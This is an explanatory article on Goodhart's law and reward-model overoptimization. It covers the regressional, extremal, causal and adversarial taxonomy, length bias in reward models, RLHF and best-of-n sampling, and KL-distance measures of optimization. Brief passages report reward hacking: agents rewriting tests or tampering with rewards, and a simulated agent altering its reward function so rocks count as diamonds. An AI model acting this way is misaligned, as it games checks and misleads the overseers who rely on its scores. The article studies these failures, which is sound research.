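# From Goodhart taxonomies to measured scaling laws of reward-model overoptimization

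## Proxies, reward models and the question of measurement

Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, is the observation that a measure tends to lose its value as a measure once people optimize it. It matters in machine learning because developers can rarely optimize what they want from a system, such as helpful answers, so they optimize a measurable proxy instead. This usually works for a while, but with further optimization the thing they wanted can stop improving or get worse, which researchers call overoptimization. Researchers had classified the ways this happens by 2018, and the first careful measurement of it in language models came in 2022.

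Answer length gives a simple example. Developers often train a language model with a reward model, a second model that scores each answer to predict how much a person would like it. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model on human choices between answers in WebGPT, a question-answering data set, and then trained a 7-billion-parameter language model to get high scores from it. The average answer grew from 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) to 230. To see how much of the higher score came from length alone, they grouped the answers by length into bins 20 tokens wide and compared scores before and after training within each bin. Only 2% of the gain remained. That figure is rough because few of the new answers were as short as the old ones, but the share was still only 15% in a gentler training run where the lengths overlapped more. Length mattered less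 on their other two data sets, where 27% and 53% of the gain was unrelated to it.

Longer answers can be better. A panel of simulated judges (language models standing in for people) preferred the trained model to the original 58% of the time. But Singhal and colleagues also trained a model rewarded only for coming close to a target length, and the judges preferred it to the original 56% of the time.

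A later experiment shows an actual decline. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model, against a recent reward model. On AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers and the scores are corrected for length, the win rate fell from 40.1 to 33.9 while the average answer grew from 737 tokens to 1,993. The larger Qwen3-8B also doubled the length of its answers, but its win rate rose slightly, from 50.2 to 53.5. On Arena-Hard-Auto, which Li and colleagues scored without correcting for length, the 4B model rose from 66.6 to 85.8. Whether this training run did harm therefore depends on which benchmark one trusts, and anyone who wants to measure overoptimization has to decide that first.

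The problem has persisted as models have improved. Reward hacking means getting a high reward without doing what the designers intended. Its most common form is still exploiting writing style, especially length, according to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026).

### Two wordings of Goodhart's law

Charles Goodhart, an economist who spent many years at the Bank of England, was writing about monetary policy when he stated what is now called Goodhart's law. The Reserve Bank of Australia traces the law to a paper he gave at its Sydney conference in July 1975. He wrote that any observed statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ..."

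*What is Goodhart's Law?* (Steele, 1999) explains that the regularity here is real, using the sale of wedding rings as an example. Rings sold in April predict weddings in June and, somewhat less reliably, births a year or so later. Suppose a government that wants slower population growth restricts the sale of rings. Couples will marry without rings, or have children without marrying, and the old correlation will be useless. The correlation held because of how people behaved under the old policy, and the new policy gives them reason to behave differently.

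The popular wording of Goodhart's law is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern put it this way in *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper about the auditing of British universities.

Goodhart's claim is about a relation between two quantities, which in the cases he had in mind fails because people adapt to the policy. Strathern's is about a single measure and leaves the cause of failure open, which makes it much broader. When a language model's answers grow longer, no one is adapting. The human judges made their choices beforehand and the reward model stays fixed, but the answers can reach lengths that were rare or absent when the judges chose. Strathern's claim covers this case, and so does Goodhart's if it is read literally, without the explanation about changing behavior.

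Neither sentence contains a quantity. "Collapse" and "ceases to be" suggest that a proxy stops working as soon as optimization begins, but a developer with an imperfect reward model mostly wants to know how far they can safely optimize against it.

### How a reward model is trained

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single numerical score. Developers commonly build it from an existing language model by adding an output layer that produces the score. The training data are comparisons in which a person picks the better of two answers to the same prompt. The textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025) also lists grades for single answers and rankings of longer lists, but describes the pairwise choice as one of the simplest and most common forms of feedback.

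To turn choices into scores, one needs an assumption about how the two are related. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model of 1952. If $R(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$, the probability that a judge prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{R(x,y_1)}}{e^{R(x,y_1)} + e^{R(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(R(x,y_1) - R(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Training adjusts the network to make the judges' actual choices as probable as possible. For a pair in which the judge chose $y^+$ and rejected $y^-$, this means minimizing the pairwise logistic loss

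$$L = -\log \sigma\big(R(x,y^+) - R(x,y^-)\big) = \log\big(1 + e^{R(x,y^-) - R(x,y^+)}\big).$$

When the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is one half and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss drops to 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, the loss is 2.13. The formula uses only the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the loss, and a score of 3 is meaningful only in comparison with another score.

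A reward model can learn a preference for length from the comparisons it is trained on. Suppose answers come in two lengths, the longer one wins 60% of comparisons, and the network can detect only their length. The loss is then smallest when long answers score $\log(0.6/0.4) \approx 0.41$ points more than short ones, whatever the reason the longer answers won. They may have contained more information, or, as *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) suggests, annotators may unconsciously associate length with quality.

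A small imbalance in the data can give a reward model a strong bias toward length. Singhal and colleagues found that judges favored longer answers only slightly in all three of their data sets, yet on WebGPT the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The model seems to have learned mostly to prefer longer answers. When they balanced the WebGPT data for length, the correlation almost disappeared, and the model's accuracy at picking the judges' preferred answer fell from 61.5% to 52.6%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

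The comparisons also cover only the kinds of answers that somebody collected. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) describe a hypothetical reward model trained on data in which longer answers were always better. The model applies this rule to answers much longer than those in training, where extra length no longer helps. They had seen this happen in other experiments, in which optimized models wrote very long answers even when a short one would have been preferable.

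### How a policy is optimized against it

The language model whose answers developers want to improve is called the policy, a term from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards. Training a policy with a reward model in this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used RLHF to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. Gao and colleagues later worked in the same setting.

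Ouyang and colleagues first produced a starting policy by training GPT-3 to imitate demonstration answers that hired labelers had written for about 13,000 prompts. Labelers then ranked competing outputs for 33,000 prompts, and these rankings supplied the comparisons for training the reward model. Finally, the policy answered a third set of 31,000 prompts, which had no human labels. The reward model scored the answers, and an algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusted the policy's parameters in small steps to make high-scoring kinds of answers more probable.

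Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score to stop the policy from drifting too far. The quantity to maximize is then

$$R(x,y) - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}\big),$$

where $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, expresses how far the policy $\pi$ has moved from the starting policy, and $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty.

In training, the reward model only had to pick the better of two given answers. In this last stage, as *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) describes, its raw score serves directly as the reward, and PPO searches for text that scores high. A reward model could sort ordinary pairs quite well and still give far too high a score to text that no one would have put in a pair.

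A much simpler way to optimize is best-of-n sampling. The policy generates n answers to the same prompt, the reward model scores them, and the user gets the one with the highest score. The policy's parameters don't change. With n = 1 there is no optimization, and larger values of n select more strongly. Running the model takes more compute, since every prompt requires n answers, but best-of-n can still compete with reinforcement learning. In its work on WebGPT, a question-answering system that browses the web, OpenAI got better results by choosing the best of 64 answers than from its reinforcement learning model, perhaps partly because 64 attempts could visit many more websites.

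Optimizing against a reward model works, at least at first. Labelers preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT model to those from the original 175-billion-parameter GPT-3.

### Goal, proxy and overoptimization

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines goals and proxies in terms general enough for both central banks and language models. The goal is a function that assigns a value to every state a system can be in. Whoever controls the system knows too little to act on the goal directly, so they act on a proxy, which is another function of the same states. For a language model, a state is an answer to a prompt, the goal is how good the answer really is, and the proxy is the reward model's score.

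In practice, labelers' choices are themselves an imperfect guide to what people want. Gao and colleagues set that gap aside. In their experiments, a large, fixed "gold" reward model replaced the human judges, and its score defined the goal.

As the amount of optimization increases, which for best-of-n means a larger n, the proxy score keeps rising. The goal also rises at first, but more slowly, because some of what raises the score is no real improvement. It then levels off, peaks and starts to fall while the proxy score is still rising. Overoptimization is the stage after the peak. A developer who watches only the proxy can't detect it, because nothing happens to the proxy score at that point.

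This is narrower than what Manheim and Garrabrant call a Goodhart effect, which is any case where optimization makes the statistical relationship between goal and proxy collapse. Their definition includes cases where the goal is still rising but is well below what the proxy predicts. Stopping early in those cases would make the outcome worse, because it helps only when further optimization would take the goal past its peak and into decline.

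### From the taxonomy to the measurement

Garrabrant published the original taxonomy as a blog post on 30 December 2017, distinguishing regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial failures. His paper with Manheim followed in March 2018. In *New paper* (2018), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's announcement, Garrabrant credits Manheim with helping to write up the taxonomy and describe the mechanisms in more detail. The joint paper gives a simple model for most of the cases it distinguishes, such as a proxy equal to the goal plus random noise, but contains no data. It observes that the importance of these effects depends on how much power goes into optimizing the proxy, which is the quantity on the graph's horizontal axis, but gives no scale for it.

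In October 2022, Gao and colleagues published a paper that measured overoptimization at scale and fitted curves to it. They wrote that people had often seen overoptimization, but that human preference labels were too expensive for careful measurement. Estimating how often people prefer one policy's answers to another's takes many labels, especially when the differences are small, and fitting a curve requires many such estimates. A gold reward model supplies the labels instead, for only the cost of running it.

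Cost may not fully explain why the measurements came after the taxonomies. When Garrabrant wrote the post, RLHF was a method for simulated robots and Atari games, and the reward models that Gao and colleagues used, with up to 6 billion parameters, did not exist yet. But the description of the curve does not mention language. It requires a goal and a proxy that one can both compute, and a way to optimize the proxy gradually. It is unclear whether what Garrabrant and Manheim lacked, and the researchers of 2022 needed, was large reward models, a cheap replacement for human judges, or only the idea of running the experiment.

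## The four kinds of proxy failure described in 2017 and 2018

Garrabrant argued in 2017 that Goodhart's law refers to several mechanisms that need different remedies. He wrote $V$ for the goal and $U$ for a proxy observed to correlate with it. An earlier version from the same year, *The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse*, had only three mechanisms and left out the causal one.

Manheim and Garrabrant's joint paper adds a simple model of optimization, in which someone sets a threshold and allows only states whose proxy value reaches it. A higher threshold means more optimization pressure. This kind of selection is enough to produce regressional and extremal failure. Causal failure requires someone to intervene in the system, and adversarial failure requires another agent with different aims.

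### Regressional failure

Anyone who selects for a proxy also selects for the difference between the proxy and the goal. The simplest model is $U = V + X$, where $X$ is random noise. An answer can score high because it is good or because the noise happened to favor it, and the answers with the very highest scores usually had some of both. If $V$ and $X$ are independent and normally distributed with mean 0, and their variances are 1 and $\sigma^2$, then

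$$\mathbb{E}[V \mid U = u] = \frac{u}{1+\sigma^2}.$$

In the example from *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse*, the noise varies as much as the goal does, so an answer that scores 3 has an expected quality of 1.5.

MIRI's announcement illustrates all four kinds with basketball. Height helps a player, but the best player at the time was only 6 feet 3 inches tall, and a random 7-foot person in their twenties would probably not be as good.

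The expected value of the goal is lower than the proxy score, but it keeps rising as the score rises. Garrabrant therefore advises choosing the option with the highest score, which is still the best choice even though the score overstates its value. A proxy that correlates more closely with the goal will reduce the loss. To estimate how good the chosen option is, one can score it again with a second proxy whose errors are independent of the first proxy's. Machine-learning researchers do this when they set aside test data.

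Garrabrant considered regressional Goodhart by far the most benign of the four kinds. It is also the hardest to avoid, because it appears whenever the proxy and the goal differ at all.

### Extremal failure

Situations in which the proxy is extremely high may be very different from the ordinary ones in which people observed the correlation. For example, taller people tend to be better at basketball, but Robert Wadlow, the tallest person on record at 8 feet 11 inches, owed his height to a pituitary disorder. He needed leg braces to walk and would have struggled to play basketball.

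*The Three Levels of Goodhart’s Curse* gives a small example. Let $U$ be a whole number chosen at random from 0 to 1,000, and let $V$ equal $U$, except that $V = 0$ when $U = 1{,}000$. The two correlate almost perfectly because they differ at only one of 1,001 points. Someone who draws 10 values of $U$ and keeps the largest gets an average $V$ of about 900. Someone who draws 1,000 values will probably draw $U = 1{,}000$, so the average $V$ drops to about 370. More optimization makes the outcome worse, which cannot happen in the normal model of regressional failure above.

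Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish two ways this can happen. One is an insufficient model, where the same relationship holds everywhere but the proxy's designer saw only part of it or deliberately simplified it. Suppose the goal is $V = U - 0.01U^3$. For values of $U$ up to 2, the cubic term subtracts at most 4% of $U$, and a designer could reasonably ignore it. But $V$ peaks at about 3.8 when $U$ is 5.8 and falls back to zero at $U = 10$. A better model, fitted to more data, would have prevented the mistake.

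The other way is a change of regime, in which a different relationship applies beyond some point. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of an instrument that reads too low once the wind exceeds the speed it was built for. Even a perfect account of how its readings relate to wind damage at ordinary speeds will be wrong in a storm.

Garrabrant's remedy is to choose an option with a high proxy value, but not so high that it lies far outside the domain where the proxy was learned. He names two techniques for this: quantilization, which picks at random from, say, the top 10% of options instead of taking the best one, and regularization, which adds a penalty for extreme solutions, as the KL penalty in RLHF does. Both would be a mistake in the normal model of regressional failure, where choosing a lower proxy value gives up some of the goal for no benefit.

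### A best-of-n curve from 2017

Garrabrant separated regressional from extremal failure using the example of two correlated quantities with a joint normal distribution. These always show regressional failure but never extremal failure, however hard one selects. He then changed the example slightly by removing every point outside a large circle around the center. The circle represents a limit on what is possible, and this limit need not preserve the correlation.

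He gave no figures, but suppose $U$ and $V$ each have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, and the circle has a radius of 5. The circle would exclude only about one point in 5,000, so a researcher looking at ordinary data would hardly notice it. At a given $U$, the correlation predicts an average $V$ of $0.8U$, while the circle limits $V$ to at most $\sqrt{25 - U^2}$. At $U = 3$ the prediction is 2.4 and the limit is 4, so the boundary makes almost no difference. At $U = 4$ the prediction of 3.2 exceeds the limit of 3, and at $U = 5$ $V$ can only be 0.

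Now apply best-of-n sampling to these points, keeping the one with the highest $U$. The averages come out approximately as follows.

| Points drawn | $U$ of the chosen point | $V$ of the chosen point | $V$ if there were no boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.2 | 2.5 | 2.6 |
| 10,000 | 3.7 | 2.7 | 3.1 |
| 100,000 | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3.5 |
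| 1,000,000 | 4.2 | 2.4 | 3.9 |

The goal rises until around 10,000 draws and then falls, while the proxy keeps rising. This is overoptimization as defined in the 2022 experiments, in an example that requires no language model or human labels. Garrabrant described the same pattern. At first, more sampling finds points that are better on both the proxy and the goal, but eventually it finds points near the edge where $V$ is close to 0.

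$V$ falls very slowly after its peak. After a billion draws, the chosen point still has an average $V$ of about 1.8, which is higher than after 10 draws. For most of the range in the table, the loss is mainly a failure to gain as much as the correlation would suggest. At a million draws, $V$ is only 0.3 below its peak but 1.5 below the expected value.

### Causal failure

A proxy can correlate with a goal because the goal causes it, or because the two have a common cause. If someone then raises the proxy by some route that bypasses the goal, the goal stays where it was. In MIRI's example, a person who wants to be taller notices that height goes with basketball skill and starts practicing basketball. (Here height is the goal and skill is the proxy, the reverse of the other basketball examples.)

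Garrabrant's test for causal failure is whether it disappears when one selects cases in which the proxy is already high, instead of making the proxy high. For example, picking the best basketball players out of a crowd would yield tall people. Best-of-n chooses among finished answers, so it should be safe from causal failure in this sense. Garrabrant recommended choosing among existing options where possible, and otherwise using statistical methods to work out the causal structure and checking that the proxy causes the goal before intervening on it.

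Manheim and Garrabrant describe three kinds of intervention that cause the trouble:

- Someone intervenes on a shared cause. A teacher whose students take two correlated tests trains them in test-taking generally. Scores may rise on both tests, but the remaining differences between students now come from other factors, so one score predicts the other less well.
- Someone intervenes on an intermediate link in the chain from goal to proxy. If the goal affects $X$ and $X$ affects the proxy, fixing $X$ makes proxy and goal independent. The proxy may go up, and the goal need not change at all.
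- Someone sets the proxy directly, as when a teacher changes the grades.

Causal failure does not require the person to be mistaken about anything. A planner may use an accurate model of a region's wind to site windmills, but enough windmills will slow the wind and invalidate the model. A mistaken picture of the causes is also not enough to produce causal failure. If the person only selects among existing options, the mistake shows up as extra noise or as a relationship that breaks at the extremes, which Manheim and Garrabrant count as regressional and extremal failure, respectively.

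In 2017 Garrabrant could not think of a good example from AI, and thought most AI systems did not operate in environments where the problem would arise. Krakovna and Kumar gave one in *Classifying specification problems as variants of Goodhart’s Law* (2019). In a simulated environment called Rocks & Diamonds, an agent is supposed to deliver diamonds to a goal area, but it can also alter the reward function so that rocks count. This increases its reward without delivering more diamonds. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* lists rewriting tests and tampering with rewards among the known exploits of AI agents that write code and use tools.

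### Adversarial failure

When someone optimizes a proxy, other agents who know about it have a reason to make their own goals coincide with it. For example, aspiring professional basketball players might lie about their height if teams select for it. *The Three Levels of Goodhart's Curse* describes a company that wants a working product and rewards programmers for the number of lines they write. A programmer who would rather do nothing all day can satisfy this measure, though not the company's goal, by writing a script that generates useless lines.

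An adversary can also exploit extremal failure. Corrupting the proxy everywhere may be hard, but someone picking the highest proxy value will look at only a few extreme cases, so the adversary needs to corrupt only those.

Garrabrant had few remedies to offer. Keeping the proxy secret may work against adversaries of ordinary ability. Against more capable ones, he suggested choosing a proxy so simple, and optimizing it so hard, that adversaries have almost no influence on what maximizes it. If the proxy is reaching Mars as quickly as possible, a plan that also serves someone else's goals should lose to one that doesn't. He acknowledged that this was not a good plan, because such a proxy would lead to extremal failure. For example, the fastest trip to Mars may require accelerations that no passenger survives.

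In their 2018 paper, Manheim and Garrabrant divide adversarial failure by whether the optimizer gives the other agent an incentive. They call the cases without one "adversarial misalignment". In these cases, the agent acts first, knowing which proxy the optimizer will use later. Suppose the proxy is $V + X$, and the agent has a goal $W$. The agent narrows the options to those where the product $W \cdot X$ is large, so that among the remaining options, a high $X$ tends to come with a high $W$. When the optimizer then selects for $V + X$, it gets some $X$ along with $V$, as always happens in regressional failure, but the agent's earlier selection means it also gets $W$.

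A proxy failure caused by an incentive is called a cobra effect. The name comes from a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. An incentive gives the agent a reason to pursue the proxy alongside its existing goals. The agent may then change the causal structure, as the breeders did, or may only select more intensely among existing options, which worsens regressional or extremal failure.

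### Objections to the classification

An online reply, *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”*, objects that the adversarial category is too broad to be very useful. It covers both a badly designed tax threshold and executives who inflate earnings reports to get bonuses, which have little in common. The reply also points out that Garrabrant defines regressional and extremal failure statistically but adversarial failure in terms of agents, so nobody can show that the four kinds exclude each other or cover everything. The critic came to accept this as probably the best one can do.

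Manheim answered that he and Garrabrant had said adversarial failure was less clear than the other kinds. In later work he concluded that all multi-agent failures are really single-agent failures brought about by misaligned goals or poor coordination. On this reading, "adversarial" describes who causes the failure, while the other three terms describe how it happens. Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who changes grades fits this reading. They count it as causal if the teacher is the one optimizing, and as a different case if the teacher is an agent working for someone else. A language model that rewrites its tests could be classified either way, depending on whether one regards it as the developer's tool or as an agent.

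The critic's other main objection is that regressional failure isn't Goodhart's law at all. If taller players are better on average across the whole range of heights, height is as good a measure among the tallest players as among the rest. It was imperfect to begin with, and optimization has not made it worse. Garrabrant had some sympathy for this view, having described regressional failure in 2017 as just the drawback of using a proxy.

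Whether the objection succeeds depends on what "a good measure" means. With a correlation of 0.8 and no boundary, each additional point of $U$ brings 0.8 points of $V$ on average, however high $U$ already is. But among the top 1% of cases by $U$, the correlation between $U$ and $V$ is only about 0.38, because these cases differ little in $U$ but still differ a good deal in $V$. The critic mentions this drop and sets it aside as a technicality. The drop arguably meets Manheim and Garrabrant's definition, which is a collapse of the statistical relationship. But a developer deciding whether to continue optimizing should care about the average gain in $V$ per point of $U$, and by that standard the critic is right.

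### Later classifications

Krakovna and Kumar sorted the failures by the design stage at which they arise. Regressional failure arises between what the designer wants and the best approximation that the chosen formalism allows. Extremal failure arises between that approximation and the objective the designer writes down. It can come from a change of regime, as when a boat circles to hit the same reward blocks instead of following the racetrack, or from an insufficient model, as when an agent breaks a vase because its objective doesn't mention vases. Causal failure arises when the objective becomes running code that the agent can tamper with. Krakovna and Kumar were unsure about the boundary between regressional and extremal failure, since a poor formalism could also go wrong in systematic ways that look extremal. They could not place adversarial failure at a single stage, because an adversary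 can exploit any of these gaps.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) give reason to doubt that regressional failure is always mild. In *On Goodhart’s law, with an application to value alignment*, they keep the model in which the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, and vary the distribution of the noise. With normal noise, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top cases approaches zero extremely slowly. If the noise follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal, so that enormous errors are rare but not vanishingly so, the correlation becomes negative.

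*When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) explains why. With normal distributions, very large values are so rare that a high total most likely combines moderate amounts of goal and noise. With heavy-tailed noise, a high total most likely comes from one enormous error and an ordinary value of the goal. As selection gets stronger, the expected goal therefore rises at first and then returns to where it started. Garrabrant's advice to take the highest score fails here, even though the noise is independent and there is no boundary or second regime. Independent noise cannot bring the expected goal below its starting average, but El-Mhamdi and Hoang show that the harm can be unlimited without independence. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) extends the argument to RLHF, where a KL penalty does not remove the problem if the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed.

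Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) classify these outcomes in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. There is no Goodhart effect if the proxy stays informative and the goal approaches its maximum. The effect is benign if the correlation between proxy and goal vanishes but the goal still approaches its maximum, weak if the goal stays below some level short of the maximum, and strong if it approaches its minimum. When the goal and noise are normally distributed, the effect is benign, even if the two are correlated, provided the goal varies more than the noise. This scheme is more exact than Garrabrant's but less useful to a developer deciding what to fix. It also concerns only the limit of infinite optimization, which in the example with the circle is $V = 0$, far from any value in the table.

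*Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions* (Mateusz, 2025) presents work from the research group Convergence Analysis that re-sorts proxy failures by cause. It treats every failure as a mistake about a causal diagram. The optimizer may be wrong about the structure (which variables affect which), the function (how strongly they do so and in what functional form), or the randomness (how the chance components are distributed). The typology also classifies mistakes by how they arose. The optimizer may have learned something false, something true that later stopped being true, or something that would have stayed true if the optimizer's own action had not changed it.

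This scheme treats causal failure as an error of structure and extremal failure as an error of function. It treats adversarial failure as a change in the world between learning and acting, which removes the mixture of statistical and agent-based definitions that the earlier critic disliked. Regressional failure fits less well. Mateusz places it where an intervention affects the measure directly as well as through the goal. But someone who picks the highest of ten fixed scores affects none of them, and still picks one that is too high on average. Heavy-tailed noise fits more naturally, as an error about randomness. Mateusz's examples include planners who assume that severe accidents follow a thin-tailed distribution and so prepare too little for the worst ones.

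### What the accounts could not predict

None of this gave a developer in 2018 a way to calculate when to stop optimizing. Manheim and Garrabrant's threshold measures optimization pressure in units of the proxy, which differ between reward models. Garrabrant's count of sampled points is closer to a standard unit, but it applies only to optimization by sampling and gives no way to convert an hour of reinforcement learning into an equivalent number of draws.

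The accounts also lacked magnitudes. The correlation of 0.8 and the radius of 5 are invented, and neither Garrabrant nor Manheim proposed a way to find the corresponding values for an actual proxy. The location of the peak depends heavily on these values. If the radius is 4 instead of 5, the goal peaks at around 1,000 draws instead of 10,000. Ordinary data would do little to help identify the right radius, since even the smaller circle excludes only about three points in a thousand.

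## How the amount of optimization is measured

A unit for optimization pressure should work for any proxy, and ideally for any way of optimizing it. In *Measuring Optimization Power*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, proposed measuring optimization in bits. If a random choice has probability p of doing at least as well as the outcome achieved, the amount of optimization is log₂(1/p) bits. In an example from *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, achieving the second-best of eight outcomes counts as 2 bits, because a quarter of the outcomes are at least that good.

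Garrabrant and Abram Demski later warned against "optimizing too hard" in *Embedded Agency* (2019), but gave no way to measure how much optimization is too much. Researchers working with reward models adopted the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, also called KL distance, which is closely related to Yudkowsky's unit and was already used as a penalty in RLHF.

### KL distance

The KL distance depends on how much more or less probable each answer has become. For an optimized policy $\pi$ and a starting policy $\pi_{\text{start}}$, it is

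$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{start}}) = \sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)},$$

where the sum runs over all possible answers $y$ to a prompt $x$. Researchers then average over prompts. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, which is about 1.44 bits.

Suppose a prompt has only three possible answers, A, B and C, and the starting policy gives them with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. After optimization the probabilities are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. The KL distance is

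$$0.1 \log\frac{0.1}{0.5} + 0.3 \log\frac{0.3}{0.3} + 0.6 \log\frac{0.6}{0.2} \approx -0.16 + 0 + 0.66 = 0.50 \text{ nats}.$$

A policy that always answered C would be $\log(1/0.2) = 1.61$ nats away, the maximum for any policy limited to these three answers. "Distance" is a slightly loose term, because swapping the two policies gives 0.59 nats instead of 0.50.

Researchers estimate a trained policy's KL divergence from the original policy using answers sampled from the trained policy, because they can't sum over every possible text. They divide each answer's probability under the trained policy by its probability under the original, then average the logarithms of these ratios.

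*Measuring Goodhart's law*, a post that Jacob Hilton and Leo Gao wrote for OpenAI in April 2022, six months before their larger study with Schulman, explains why KL divergence measures optimization. Suppose someone draws answers from the starting policy until one falls into a chosen set, and each draw has probability $p$ of doing so. The resulting policy has a KL divergence of $-\log p$ nats from the starting policy. The pressure applied by Manheim and Garrabrant's threshold can therefore be measured in nats, regardless of the proxy's scale. If one answer in ten passes the threshold, the pressure is 2.3 nats, and if one in a hundred does, it is 4.6.

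### The formula for best-of-n

For best-of-n sampling, the KL distance follows from n alone:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

To see why, let $u$ be the share of the starting policy's answers that score lower than the chosen one. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The best of n answers has a rank below $u$ only if all n do, which has probability $u^n$, so its density is $n u^{n-1}$. If no two answers tie, the rank identifies the answer, and the KL distance between the policies equals the one between these two distributions of ranks:

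$$\int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\big(n u^{n-1}\big)\, du = \log n + (n-1)\,\mathbb{E}[\log u] = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

The last step uses the fact that $\log u$ averages $-1/n$ under this density.

When n is large, the KL divergence for best-of-n is almost one nat less than $\log n$. It would be $\log n$ if best-of-n always picked at random from the top $1/n$ of answers, but there is about a 37% chance that none of the n answers falls in that top fraction, so best-of-n is less selective.

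| n | KL distance in nats | Threshold with the same KL distance |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.64 | top 53% |
| 64 | 3.2 | top 4.2% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | top 0.27% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | top 0.0045% |

The formula does not include the proxy, the policy or the prompt, so a researcher can calculate the KL distance before running anything. OpenAI's *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) already used the formula, giving 1.2 nats for best-of-8 and 5.2 for best-of-512. The formula also converts Garrabrant's count of sampled points into nats. In the example with the circle of radius 5, the goal peaks at around 10,000 draws, or 8.2 nats.

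### When the formula is only an upper bound

The derivation does not hold if the policy often produces the same answer twice. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with one good and one bad answer, each with probability one half. Best-of-n returns the bad answer only if all n draws are bad. At n = 4 the true KL distance is 0.46 nats, while the formula gives 0.64. At n = 64 the policy almost always returns the good answer, and the true value has leveled off at $\log 2 = 0.69$ nats. The formula's value is 3.2 nats at that point and keeps growing with n.

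Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula never underestimates the KL distance and that its error is at most $2n(n-1)$ times the probability that two independent answers to a prompt are identical. For answers a paragraph long, that probability is usually tiny. If it is one in a trillion, the error stays below 0.01 nats even at n = 60,000. The error can be large for short answers. If the best answer to an arithmetic question has a probability of 1%, the true KL distance levels off at 4.6 nats however many answers one draws.

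Mroueh (2024), in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models*, worked out when the formula is exact. Every answer must have its own score, and the scores must vary continuously, which requires infinitely many possible answers. A language model with a maximum answer length has only finitely many, so the formula gives only an upper bound, and later papers such as *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) state it that way. The correction probably matters little for the 2022 measurements, which used prompts for open-ended answers, but results for prompts with one obvious short answer would appear too far to the right on the graph.

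### Why gains grow like the square root of KL distance

Each additional nat of optimization yields a smaller gain than the one before, even when the proxy is perfect. If scores are normally distributed, the expected gain from best-of-n is the expected maximum of n normal draws. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates this as $(0.2069 \log\log n + 0.942)^4$ standard deviations. The table uses this formula, where $d$ is the square root of the KL distance.

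| n | d | Expected gain | Gain per nat | Gain per unit of d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.63 | 1.30 |
| 64 | 1.78 | 2.34 | 0.74 | 1.31 |
| 1,000 | 2.43 | 3.24 | 0.55 | 1.33 |
| 60,000 | 3.16 | 4.28 | 0.43 | 1.35 |

The gain per nat drops by about three-quarters, while the gain per unit of $d$, the square root of the KL distance, hardly changes. This is because the expected maximum grows roughly like $\sqrt{2 \log n}$, and the KL distance is close to $\log n$ for large $n$.

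No other method can do much better. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, prove this in a few lines, on the way to a law that joins KL distance with the amount of preference data. Suppose the reward $R$ has mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $\sigma$ under the starting policy and is normally distributed. For a policy $K$ nats away and any positive number $t$, a standard inequality from information theory gives

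$$t \cdot \text{gain} \le K + \log \mathbb{E}_{\text{start}}\big[e^{t(R-\mu)}\big] = K + \frac{t^2\sigma^2}{2}.$$

Dividing by $t$ and choosing the $t$ that makes the right-hand side smallest, which is $\sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, leaves

$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2K}.$$

At the KL distance of best-of-1,000, the limit is 3.44 standard deviations, and best-of-n achieves 3.24. Mroueh showed that the same limit holds for any reward whose tails are no heavier than those of a normal distribution, whatever the training algorithm.

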